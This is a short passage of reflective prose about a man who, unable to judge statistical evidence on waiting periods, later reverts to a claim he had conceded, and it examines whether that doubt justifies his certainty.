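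He may also be too sure of himself. He may say that anyone can prove anything with statistics, and that he can't tell a good argument from a clever one. That is a reason not to change his mind in one evening, but it applies equally to the arguments that first convinced him. He could consistently say that he doesn't know whether waiting periods save lives and opposes them for other reasons, but his inability to judge the evidence is no reason to be certain that they do no good.

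The hardest part of his behavior to defend is that he returned to that claim a week later. If he had decided that the studies were flawed, or that his friend had misled him, he would have had a reason to doubt them. If he forgot what he had conceded, he wasn't being dishonest, but forgetting the evidence gave him no new reason to think it was wrong.
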